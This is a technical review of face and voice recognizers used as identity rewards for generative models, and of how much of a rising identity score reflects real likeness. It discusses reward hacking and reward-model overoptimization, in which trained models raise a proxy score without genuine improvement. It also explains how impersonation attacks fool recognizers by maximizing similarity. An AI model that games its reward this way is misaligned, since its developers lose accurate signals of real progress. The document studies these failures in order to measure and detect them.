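# Face and voice recognition models as rewards: how much of the gain is real likeness

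## How a recognizer scores identity and becomes a reward

Automatic face and speaker recognition now rely on neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs or recordings to tell people apart. Such a network, called a recognizer, turns a photograph or recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings is the identity score, and a higher score is stronger evidence that both samples come from the same person. Border control, phone unlocking and police work all rely on these scores. Developers of generative models also use them as identity rewards, training or steering a generator of faces or voices so that its output scores higher against a photograph or recording of a real person.

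When the score rises under such training, some of the rise may be likeness, meaning resemblance that people would recognize if they compared the output with the real person. The rest may come from patterns that raise the recognizer's score but that nobody would take for a resemblance. The score combines the two, so it can't be used on its own to tell how much of the rise is likeness.

The question comes up in four tasks. Face swapping puts one person's identity onto the face in another picture while keeping the pose, expression and background. Identity-preserving image and video generation places a given person in new scenes. Zero-shot voice cloning, as *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes it, produces speech in a target speaker's voice from a short recording, with no further training on that speaker. In model inversion, an optimizer alters an image until a trained classifier assigns it with high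 confidence to one class, such as one person. The resulting image is meant to show what that class looks like.

### From photograph to score

A deployed face recognition system first finds the face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates and scales the picture to a standard template, and crops it. The network receives only the crop. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *ArcFace*, describe a widely used way of training that network, which treats recognition as sorting photographs among all the people in the training set. One of their training sets, which they cleaned automatically, holds 11.96 million images of about 493,000 people. The network maps each photograph to an embedding of 512 numbers, and every person in the set also has a learned vector of the same length, the class centre. The method scales embeddings and centres to length one, so that only the angle between them matters. Training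 then minimizes

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle between the photograph and the centre of the right person, θ_j the angle to the centre of person j, s a fixed scale and m the margin. The loss is small only if the photograph lies much closer to its own centre than to any other. The margin makes this harder on purpose. At 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, a photograph that stands 30 degrees from its centre enters the loss as if it stood at 59, so training goes on pulling it inward. Over a training run the typical angle to the right centre falls from around 90 degrees to around 30. No term in the loss refers to human perception; it favours whatever separates the people in the set.

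After training the class centres are no longer needed, since a working system has to compare people who were never in the training data. It compares embeddings directly, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

An example with three numbers in place of 512 shows the arithmetic. Suppose a reference photograph has the embedding a = (2, 1, 2), and two other photographs have b = (1, 2, 2) and c = (2, 1, −2). Each has length 3, because the squares add up to 9. The product a · b is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. For c, the product is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 and the score is 1/9, or 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees. Doubling every number in b would not change the score, because the product and the length of b would both double. Scores run from −1 to 1. Speaker recognizers work the same way, with recordings in place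 of photographs.

### The threshold

A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold, and pairs that reach it count as the same person. The false accept rate, or false match rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false non-matches, so Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards agency NIST, treats the choice as a policy decision for the system's owner.

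In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) report a threshold of 0.28 for their ArcFace model at a false accept rate of 0.1%. In the example above, b would pass and c would fail. They computed the threshold on all pairs of images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. That makes about 87 million pairs, nearly all of two different people, so at a rate of 0.1% the model still wrongly accepts about 87,000 pairs. A cosine of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees. This is stricter than it may look, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and their cosine rarely exceeds 0.1. A lower false accept rate requires a higher threshold. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) uses 0.356 for ArcFace at a rate of 0.01%.

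Scores from different models can't be compared directly. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using several commercial algorithms. An algorithm from 2024 gave the pair a score of 6803.72, and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people score that high on either algorithm. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is higher than 0.4118.

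Even for a single model, the threshold depends on whether the face is cropped and aligned first. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined thirteen published methods for protecting photographs against face recognition and found that ten were evaluated with the same four thresholds, copied from paper to paper since 2021. These thresholds keep the false accept rate near the intended 1% on aligned crops, but the rate rises to between 2.3% and 5.4% on the whole, unaligned images that several of the methods use. The kind of face also matters. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each recognizer and warns that one calibrated on Labeled Faces in the Wild may miss its target rate on synthetic faces. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026)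 reports that, even within one model, the same cosine corresponds to different probabilities of a match in different regions of the embedding space.

On its own, a 0.1 rise in the identity score after training could mean that outputs went from not matching the subject to matching, or that outputs that already matched scored higher. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, address this by reporting the share of outputs above the threshold for a range of thresholds. They also average the embeddings of several photographs of the subject, so that the pose or lighting in any one photograph matters less. They caution that images with similar embeddings may not look alike to people, and neither step solves that problem.

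### From score to objective

The simplest way to train on the score is as a loss, a quantity that training drives down:

L_id = 1 − cos(f(generated), f(reference))

where f is the recognizer. *HYDRO* (2026), which presents a system that replaces faces to hide who is in a picture, uses this loss for a network that tries to undo the replacement. The network's full objective adds two terms for closeness to the original picture, one that compares pixels and one that compares visual features. Such mixtures are normal, and the weights decide how much the recognizer counts.

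The loss reaches zero only at a cosine of 1, but genuine photographs score lower. Deng and colleagues observed an angle of 30 degrees between genuine photographs and the person's own class centre, which is a cosine of 0.87. An optimizer with this loss can therefore keep raising an output's score after it matches that of a real photograph.

When the score serves as a reward, the generator is trained to raise it, and the score's gradient can be passed back into the generator. This involves calculating how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, and then how a change in each of the generator's parameters would alter those pixels. *UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators this way, with the cosine similarity between the generated and reference faces as the reward. For pictures of several people, an assignment algorithm first pairs each generated face with a reference.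 The reward then rises with similarity within each pair and falls with similarity to anyone else's reference.

*Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for video. Its generator starts from random noise and removes it in eight steps. ArcFace scores each finished frame against all the faces in a real video of the person, which discourages the generator from copying the expression in a single picture. The gradient runs back through the last four steps. A KL penalty discourages the generator's output distribution from moving away from that of the original generator.

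Reinforcement learning can do without the gradient of the recognizer, because it needs only a score for each finished sample. Voice cloning systems often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator produces several candidates for one prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In *F5R-TTS* (2025) the reward R combines speaker similarity, measured by the cosine, with a term for getting the words right, and each candidate i receives the advantage

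A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Three candidates with rewards of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do three with rewards of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702. The formula therefore gives a difference of 0.001, which perhaps no listener would notice, the same weight as a difference of 0.1.

The technique has reached commercial products. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a voice cloning model for talking videos whose training includes a GRPO stage with rewards for intelligibility and speaker similarity. *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model whose reward counts a candidate's speaker similarity only if its words are correct, so a close voice cannot make up for wrong content. This rule prevents one form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. But the rule checks only the words, so it does not establish what in the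 audio raises the speaker score.

A developer can also reward the recognizer's yes-or-no decision instead of its score. *FlexiVoice* (2026) compared the two for emotional speech. Rewarding the yes-or-no verification result clearly improved performance, while rewarding a continuous similarity score left it about the same or worse, apparently because expressive speech lowers the similarity. The two signals came from different recognizers, so the difference may not come only from the type of reward. Still, unlike a cosine reward, a yes-or-no reward stops increasing once the sample passes.

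The choice between gradients and sampled rewards is partly practical. Shen and colleagues preferred a gradient because videos generated from one prompt were so similar that comparing them within a group provided little training signal.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually by optimization, so that a model's output differs from human judgment. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines two types. Let f₁ be the model, f₂ an ideal judge such as a group of human annotators, x an original input on which f₁ and f₂ agree, and x′ the altered version of x.

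| | Model | Judge | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type II | f₁(x′) ≠ f₁(x) | f₂(x′) = f₂(x) | small |
| Type I | f₁(x′) = f₁(x) | f₂(x′) ≠ f₂(x) | large |

Tang and colleagues illustrate the two types with a handwritten 3 and a classifier that has 98.64% test accuracy. In Type II, a slight disturbance makes the classifier output 8, though any reader would still call the digit a 3. In Type I, the digit turns into an 8, but the classifier still outputs 3. They trace Type II to features that the classifier uses and the judge ignores, and Type I to features that the judge uses and the classifier misses.

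For identity, f₁ is the recognizer's decision that a picture shows a certain person, and f₂ is the judgment of people who compare the picture with that person. In the impersonation attacks that Deb and colleagues study, a face changes so little that it still looks like the attacker, yet the recognizer matches it to somebody else. f₁ has changed and f₂ has not, as in Type II. A Type I example would begin with a true picture of the person and change it until people saw a stranger, while the recognizer still reported a match. Both end with a picture that the recognizer accepts and people do not. This could happen in either way when a generator is trained. The recognizer may start to accept its output even though the output looks no more like the person, or the output may start to look less like the person while the score stays the same. If the likeness improves, f₁ and f₂ change together.

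An impersonation attack and a likeness reward can use the same identity loss. Deb and colleagues train their attack to minimize one minus the cosine between the altered face and a photograph of the target, which is the identity loss given above. Their objective also includes a term that limits how far the picture may depart from the attacker's own face. An ordinary generator has no such limit and can produce a real likeness, but nothing in the identity term requires one.

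### Verifying and rewarding

A published false accept rate applies to the conditions under which it was measured. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require biometric systems to have a false match rate of at most one in 10,000, measured with "zero-effort" impostors, people who make no attempt to resemble anyone. The guidelines state that this rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Partly for this reason, they allow biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, and they prohibit voice comparison.

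A recognizer's false accept rate is a poor guide to how it performs as a reward, because training selects samples that score well, whereas the samples in ordinary traveller checks mostly weren't made to do so. Selection alone makes a large difference. Suppose a recognizer falsely accepts 0.1% of strangers, and somebody draws 1,000 independent faces, none closer to the target than a stranger's would be, and keeps the one with the best score. The chance that it passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Gradient training searches far more efficiently than this random sampling. Grother says on one of his slides that an impostor spoofs a face recognition system by maximizing the similarity score, which is also what an identity reward trains a generator to do.

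The score can still be a useful guide before training begins. Cheng and colleagues generated images from different random seeds and found that the one with the highest reward preserved the person's identity better than the one with the lowest, which they took as a sign that the reward was reliable. But those images came from generators that had not yet trained on the reward, so the comparison only supports using the score to rank samples that were not optimized against it. Testing whether the ranking still holds after training requires judges that had no part in the training, either people or a held-out recognizer.

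## Why a high identity score need not mean likeness

Training corrects a recognizer only on the photographs or recordings in its training set, which fill very little of the space of possible inputs. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and most combinations of them look like television static. Images that look like photographs lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer directions of movement than the space around it.

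Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, consider the best possible classifier, one that knows exactly how often each class produces each image. It would compute the probability of class i for an image x as

p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σ_j p(x | j)

If an image is one that no person's face would ever produce, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for the probability that it shows a particular person, so there is no correct answer. A trained recognition network still outputs a score for that image, and an optimizer can still raise it.

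They also tested real networks close to the manifold by training classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and adding random noise of a fixed size to the pictures. The outputs of classifiers with ordinary training changed more when the noise pointed off the manifold, in directions in which real photographs do not vary, than when it pointed along it.

This explains how an optimizer that changes pixels freely can reach a high score with an image that resembles noise, but it explains less about modern generators, whose outputs nearly always look like real faces.

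### Features the recognizer misses

A convincing face can differ from the reference in ways the recognizer does not detect. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with samples that have three features, which people sort by features 1 and 2. In the training data, features 1 and 3 happen to separate the classes just as well, so the classifier learns to use that pair and reaches 100% accuracy. Changing feature 3 then gives a Type II example, in which only the classifier's output changes. Changing feature 2 gives a Type I example, in which people notice a change that does not affect the classifier.

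They also built a case where the missing features can be counted. A small network had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 0.8 from points on a sphere of radius 1, in 100 dimensions. Its design let it use only 90 of them, yet it made fewer than one error in 10,000. Moving a point along the other ten dimensions could take it from the small sphere to the large one without changing the output. Embeddings probably have a similar weakness, since 512 numbers can't hold everything in a photograph.

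Tang and colleagues tested FaceNet, a face recognizer with 99.05% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. From each of 1,000 celebrity photographs, they generated a face of the other gender that FaceNet was still meant to match to the original. Thirty annotators checked that the results were faces of the other gender. On average, 69.8% of the attempts succeeded. A recognizer that still matches two faces after a change as coarse as gender may well match them after subtler changes. But FaceNet is an early model, and the rate for current recognizers could be quite different. Model inversion researchers have since argued that a reconstruction that the classifier accepts and people reject is also a Type I example.

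### Features people cannot see

A recognizer may also respond to patterns that are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns carry real information. They define a feature f as a function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

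E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

so that its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to each image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps a model make correct predictions, but a tiny change to the input can make it misleading. For instance, if most photographs of one person came from the same camera, the camera's faint noise pattern would help identify that person, and a tiny change to the pixels could erase or imitate it. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

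In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph in CIFAR-10, chose another class for it, altered the pixels slightly until a classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture that still showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. The network got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training and 10% for guessing.

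Those alterations might have contained a little visible information about the new class. A stricter version gave every class a fixed replacement, so that all dogs became cats, for example, and the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network's accuracy was still 43.7%. Only the invisible alterations could have led it to the right answers, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

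These patterns are in the data, so networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. A generator trained to raise one recognizer's score may therefore raise a held-out recognizer's score through the same invisible features, so agreement between recognizers does not prove likeness.

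Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then altered pictures to fool one network but not others trained identically from different random starting points. Training on these pictures gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, about as good as guessing. They call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning quirks of one network's particular weights.

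The balance between bugs and shared features depends on how much the optimizer may change the image. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and tested the resulting images on four others with the same design and training data. When no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the successful examples barely affected the other four, moving their outputs by less than a tenth of the usual gap between real images of the two classes. At a limit of 8/255, that share was 0.2%. A generator in reward training has no such limit, so if the trend carries over, most of the adversarial features it picks up would also work on similar recognizers. Whether it does is very uncertain, because shared design and training data favour transfer and neither study tested face recognizers.

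Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are artifacts of the dataset, while others are entangled with visible features and look meaningless only in isolation. If this holds for faces, some of what looks like noise is part of a real likeness.

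### Image priors and readable gradients

In model inversion, an image prior restricts the search to plausible images. The optimizer changes the input z of a generator G, and the image is x = G(z). Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Let J be the matrix of how strongly each pixel responds to each component of z. One small step then changes the image by about

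−η J Jᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels and η is the step size. Any such change is a combination of the directions in which the generator can alter its image. The part of the gradient that points elsewhere drops out.

Most of the gradient lies off the manifold. Peng and colleagues define alignment as the length of the gradient's component along the manifold, divided by the gradient's full length. For two ordinary face recognition networks, it was about 0.15 and 0.18. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for a k-dimensional manifold in d dimensions, or 0.14 when k is 256 and d is 12,288. At an alignment of 0.18, only about 3% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold. Alignment also stayed low throughout inversion while the classifier's confidence steadily rose, so rising confidence did not show that the gradient had become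 more meaningful.

One study tested the hypothesis that more can be recovered about the people in a network's training data when the network is better aligned. When a face classifier was retrained to raise its alignment from 0.175 to 0.339, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the intended person rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, although the retrained model was less accurate on ordinary photographs. At an alignment of 0.406, the share fell to 69.7%. The gain is small and was measured by another network, so this is modest support for the hypothesis.

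A prior for faces in general makes an image look like a plausible face, but that face could be a stranger's. Tang and colleagues also searched through a generator, with an extra network to keep the search near real data, and still obtained faces that FaceNet accepted as the right person and people did not.

Robust training works on the recognizer itself. It makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, and the gradients of such classifiers often show outlines and parts that people can interpret. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a training objective that adds a penalty on the size of the gradient:

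loss + λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

Here f is the classifier's output, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the two terms are the parts of the gradient along the manifold and off it. A classifier needs sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, so reducing it lowers accuracy. Training first reduces sensitivity off the manifold, which does not lower accuracy.

Their classifiers followed this pattern. As the penalty grew, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most meaningful at intermediate strengths, as measured by how closely they matched the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more realistic. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, caution that Peng and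 Srinivas measure different kinds of alignment: Peng's concerns the images a generator can produce, and Srinivas's concerns the parts of the data that determine the class.

If this theory holds for faces, a moderately robust recognizer should push a generator towards changes that people can see. Experiments on which features classifiers rely on can test this prediction. But Tang and colleagues warn that removing features people do not use may make a classifier easier to deceive with Type I examples, because it still lacks the features it missed before.

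### Optimizing an imperfect proxy

Research on language models can help describe how the error grows with the amount of optimization. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this second stage of training goes too far. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

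The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and for reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed

R_bon(d) = d (α − β d)

R_RL(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, to take made-up values, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold score of 1.25 and is back at zero by d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. In the experiments the proxy score went on rising past the peak, so somebody who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

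Part of the shortfall comes from selection alone. Suppose that a proxy score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among samples with proxy score s, the expected true quality is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If a recognizer's errors varied as much as likeness, half of each increase in the score would be real. Such noise slows the gain in likeness but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to samples outside the range the proxy was trained on, where its relation to quality weakens. They also describe a causal version, in which the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as the length of an answer.

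Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty, the usual precaution, had only the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though this may depend on training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

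A later result ties the limit to how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the true gain Δ satisfies

Δ ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Extra optimization pays until K reaches roughly log(pM). After that it adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimization. More data raises the ceiling very slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, raises it by only about 40%. The peak gold scores of their language models fitted this square-root-of-log pattern closely.

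These formulas do not transfer directly to identity rewards, because a recognizer is trained on labelled photographs rather than comparisons of a generator's outputs, and both studies used another model's score as the "truth". Identity rewards should still follow the same general pattern, with real gains early and a growing gap between score and likeness later.

### When likeness may be the easiest way to score

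None of these accounts makes a false gain inevitable. If a generator already produces convincing faces of roughly the right person and is trained only briefly on the identity reward, its prior rules out most changes that would affect the score without changing the face in any plausible way. A recognizer like ArcFace has also learned to tell hundreds of thousands of people apart, which is hard to do without relying heavily on real facial structure. The visible and invisible signs of identity occur together in real photographs, so it may be difficult for a generator trained on them to produce one without the other. Making the face look more like the person could then be the easiest way to raise the score, and we would expect the early rise seen in Gao and colleagues' curves.

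This argument seems good for the start of training but weaker as training continues. In model inversion the generator usually stays fixed, but reward training changes its parameters and therefore the images it can produce, so the prior may drift. An identity loss also keeps rewarding higher scores after the output scores as high as a genuine photograph. A stronger generator may not help much either. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The turning point probably differs for every combination of generator, recognizer and training length, and theory alone can't locate it.

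### Four sources of a gain

A rise in the identity score can come from four sources, which should look different to a held-out recognizer and to people.

| Source of the gain | Held-out recognizer | People who compare the output with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Features specific to the training recognizer | Little or no rise | No closer likeness |
| Features that recognizers share but people cannot see | Score rises | No closer likeness |
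| Visible resemblance that is not identity, such as copied pose, lighting or hair | Score may rise | A similar picture, but not more clearly the same person |
| Likeness | Score rises | More clearly the same person |

Copying pose, lighting and hair can raise an identity score because a recognizer may have learned to use them. Srinivas and colleagues note that when a dataset has many varied classes, even the background can carry information about the class. If somebody wears the same hairstyle in most of their training photographs, the hairstyle helps to predict who they are. A generator can then score higher by copying it from the reference picture, although the person would be just as recognizable with different hair.

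The four sources help in reading the evidence, but their contributions need not add up exactly, because some features are entangled and the cosine is not a sum of separate parts. For example, an output embedding of (1, 2, 2) scores 0.33 against a reference embedding of (1, 0, 0). Setting either the second or the third number to zero raises the score to 0.45, and setting both to zero raises it to 1. Each change therefore adds 0.11 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second. If one change were likeness and the other an adversarial feature, there would be no single correct way to divide the total gain of 0.67 between them.

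## Scores that fall when another recognizer does the judging

The easiest way to check an identity score is to score the same outputs again with a recognizer that wasn't used in training, which takes no new training or human raters. Gains in likeness should remain, while gains from features specific to the training recognizer should mostly disappear.

Comparing scores from two recognizers is difficult mainly because recognizers share no common scale, for faces or voices. In *CLEAR* (2025), which presents a speech synthesizer, one speaker recognizer gave voices cloned by three synthesizers average scores between 0.59 and 0.66, and another gave the same three between 0.950 and 0.958. A drop in score from one recognizer to another therefore means little unless both also score a control set of outputs that were not optimized against the first.

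### Three recognizers for the same face swaps

Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*, which presents ALADDIN, a generator that swaps a face in a single step. They used 1,000 fixed pairs of photographs from FFHQ, a public collection of 70,000 face images. In each pair, the source photograph supplies the identity and the target supplies everything else. They ran ALADDIN and twelve existing face swappers on these pairs, masked everything outside the face, and measured the cosine similarity between each result and its source.

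Earlier studies had scored face swaps with a recognizer trained on a version of MS1M, a set of 5.8 million images of about 86,000 people. Two of the existing swappers, REFace and InfoSwap, had trained against that recognizer. Shchekotov and colleagues added two more recognizers. One was trained on Glint360K, and they had used it for ALADDIN's identity loss. The other was trained on WebFace, which has more than 12 million images of roughly 600,000 people. To their knowledge, none of the swappers had trained against this recognizer. All three recognizers are ArcFace models.

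| Swapper | MS1M | Glint | WebFace | Fall from MS1M to WebFace | Fall beyond ALADDIN's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFace | 0.64 (training recognizer) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| InfoSwap | 0.58 (training recognizer) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ALADDIN | 0.53 | 0.51 (training recognizer) | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0 |

ALADDIN can serve as the control because it was trained against neither the MS1M nor the WebFace recognizer. Its fall of 0.05 suggests that the MS1M recognizer gives higher scores in general. Shchekotov and colleagues found that it did so for almost every swapper, perhaps because it was trained on fewer people and separates them less sharply. Subtracting 0.05 leaves an excess fall of about 0.20 for REFace and 0.11 for InfoSwap. Scaling by ALADDIN's ratio of 0.48 to 0.53 instead gives nearly the same results, 0.19 and 0.11.

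The excess is 31% of REFace's original score and 19% of InfoSwap's, but it is probably a larger share of each swapper's gain. The gain is the score minus what the same swapper would have scored without its identity loss, and the study includes no version of either swapper without that loss. Such a version would probably still transfer some resemblance. If REFace would have scored zero without the loss, 31% of its gain failed to carry over. If it would have scored 0.30, its gain was only 0.34, and 59% of that gain failed to carry over.

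One experiment on ALADDIN itself comes closer to measuring a gain. ALADDIN is trained in two stages, and when Shchekotov and colleagues dropped the identity loss from the second, the WebFace score was 0.21 instead of 0.41. The loss therefore raised the score on a held-out recognizer by about 0.20. But they don't report the matching scores from Glint, the recognizer used for the loss, so we can't calculate how much of the training gain carried over to WebFace.

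### How much depends on the control

A single comparison model is a weak control because swappers differ in many ways besides the recognizer they trained against. Shchekotov and colleagues scored all twelve existing swappers with both the MS1M and WebFace recognizers, which provides more controls. Excluding REFace and InfoSwap, the change in score ranged from a fall of 0.14 for FaceDancer to a rise of 0.04 for InSwapper.

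| Control | Its change | Excess fall for REFace | Excess fall for InfoSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALADDIN | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Median of the ten other swappers | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| FaceDancer | −0.14 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The evidence against REFace holds up with every control, but InfoSwap's excess nearly disappears with the last one. The ten controls are also imperfect, because the study mostly doesn't identify the recognizers they trained against. A swapper trained against something close to the MS1M recognizer would show an inflated fall of its own. InSwapper's score probably rises because it takes its description of the source face from the WebFace recognizer. A recognizer that supplies a generator's input is not really held out, even if no loss uses it. All of ALADDIN's figures also come from single runs, and its developers used the same 1,000 pairs to choose among saved versions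 of the model.

Rankings avoid the problem of scale. REFace came first among the twelve existing swappers under the MS1M recognizer and seventh under WebFace. A developer choosing a swapper by the usual score would have picked REFace for a lead it did not have under WebFace. Still, its swaps preserved much of the source face's identity. When the WebFace recognizer ranked all 1,000 source faces by their similarity to a swap, the correct source came first for 88.8% of REFace's swaps, compared with 96.3% of ALADDIN's.

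A changed ranking does not prove over-optimization, however, because some disagreement between recognizers is normal. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compared three speech synthesizers using four speaker recognizers. Two consistently placed the same synthesizer furthest from the real speakers, often by a large margin, but the other two did not. Such disagreement is another reason to want several controls.

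### Training and judging with the same recognizer

This kind of failure goes undetected when the recognizer used for training is also the only one used for evaluation. *LAFR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in face restoration, which turns blurred, noisy or heavily compressed photographs into sharp ones. Restoration has an advantage over face swapping as a test, because researchers can degrade a good photograph and compare the restored version with the original.

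Li and colleagues normally use CLIP, a general image network, for their identity loss, and they judge identity by an ArcFace-based distance between the restored and original faces, where lower is better. The distance was 46.42 without an identity loss and 42.45 with the CLIP loss. When they replaced CLIP with ArcFace, it fell to 38.42, the best result. But the pictures were worse than the CLIP version's on the experiment's other four measures, which were pixel accuracy, perceptual similarity to the original, naturalness, and the positions of facial landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. Li and colleagues call the ArcFace result "metric leakage" because training had directly optimized the embedding they use to calculate the distance.

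The ArcFace loss improved the distance by 8.00, and the CLIP loss improved it by 3.97 without optimizing ArcFace, so about half of the improvement was possible without training against the judge. The other half could be leakage, or training with a face recognizer may preserve identity better than training with a general image network. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the pictures to ArcFace learning to ignore lighting, pose and texture, which a restorer has to reproduce. If they are right, a restored face could be a closer likeness but a worse photograph. The landmark results are weak evidence against this, since the average landmark error rose by about 5%.

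An older restorer, GFPGAN, shows a similar mismatch. It was trained with an ArcFace identity loss and beats Li and colleagues' model on ArcFace similarity to the original, 0.722 to 0.686, but its landmark error is about 50% higher. The two systems differ in too many other respects for this comparison to be strong evidence. Li and colleagues used neither a second recognizer nor human judges, although rescoring the restored faces with another recognizer would have been an easy way to narrow the question down.

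### Gains that mostly survive

When a study includes a baseline without optimization, rescoring with another recognizer shows what share of the gain remains. In *ExpertGen*, Shi and Fu (2025) used the gradient of an ArcFace model to steer an image generator towards a given person's face during generation, without training the generator. As a baseline, they gave the generator only a written description of the face. They rescored all the images with two other recognizers, Buffalo-l and Antelope-v2.

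| | ArcFace (used for steering) | Buffalo-l | Antelope-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description only | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Older steering method | 0.181 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
| ExpertGen | 0.594 | 0.473 | 0.516 |
| Gain of ExpertGen over text | 0.574 | 0.463 | 0.501 |

If the three scales are comparable, 81% of the gain carried over to Buffalo-l and 87% to Antelope-v2. Shi and Fu conclude that their method causes no significant adversarial behaviour. That seems a little generous, since 13% to 19% of the gain is missing and no control shows how much of this is due to differences in scale. The closest thing to a control is the older method, whose gain over text was 0.161 on ArcFace, 0.161 on Buffalo-l and 0.178 on Antelope-v2, so none of it was lost. The difference between the two methods fits the pattern that Gao and colleagues found in language models, where the gap between proxy and truth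 widens with more optimization, though the methods differ in more than strength.

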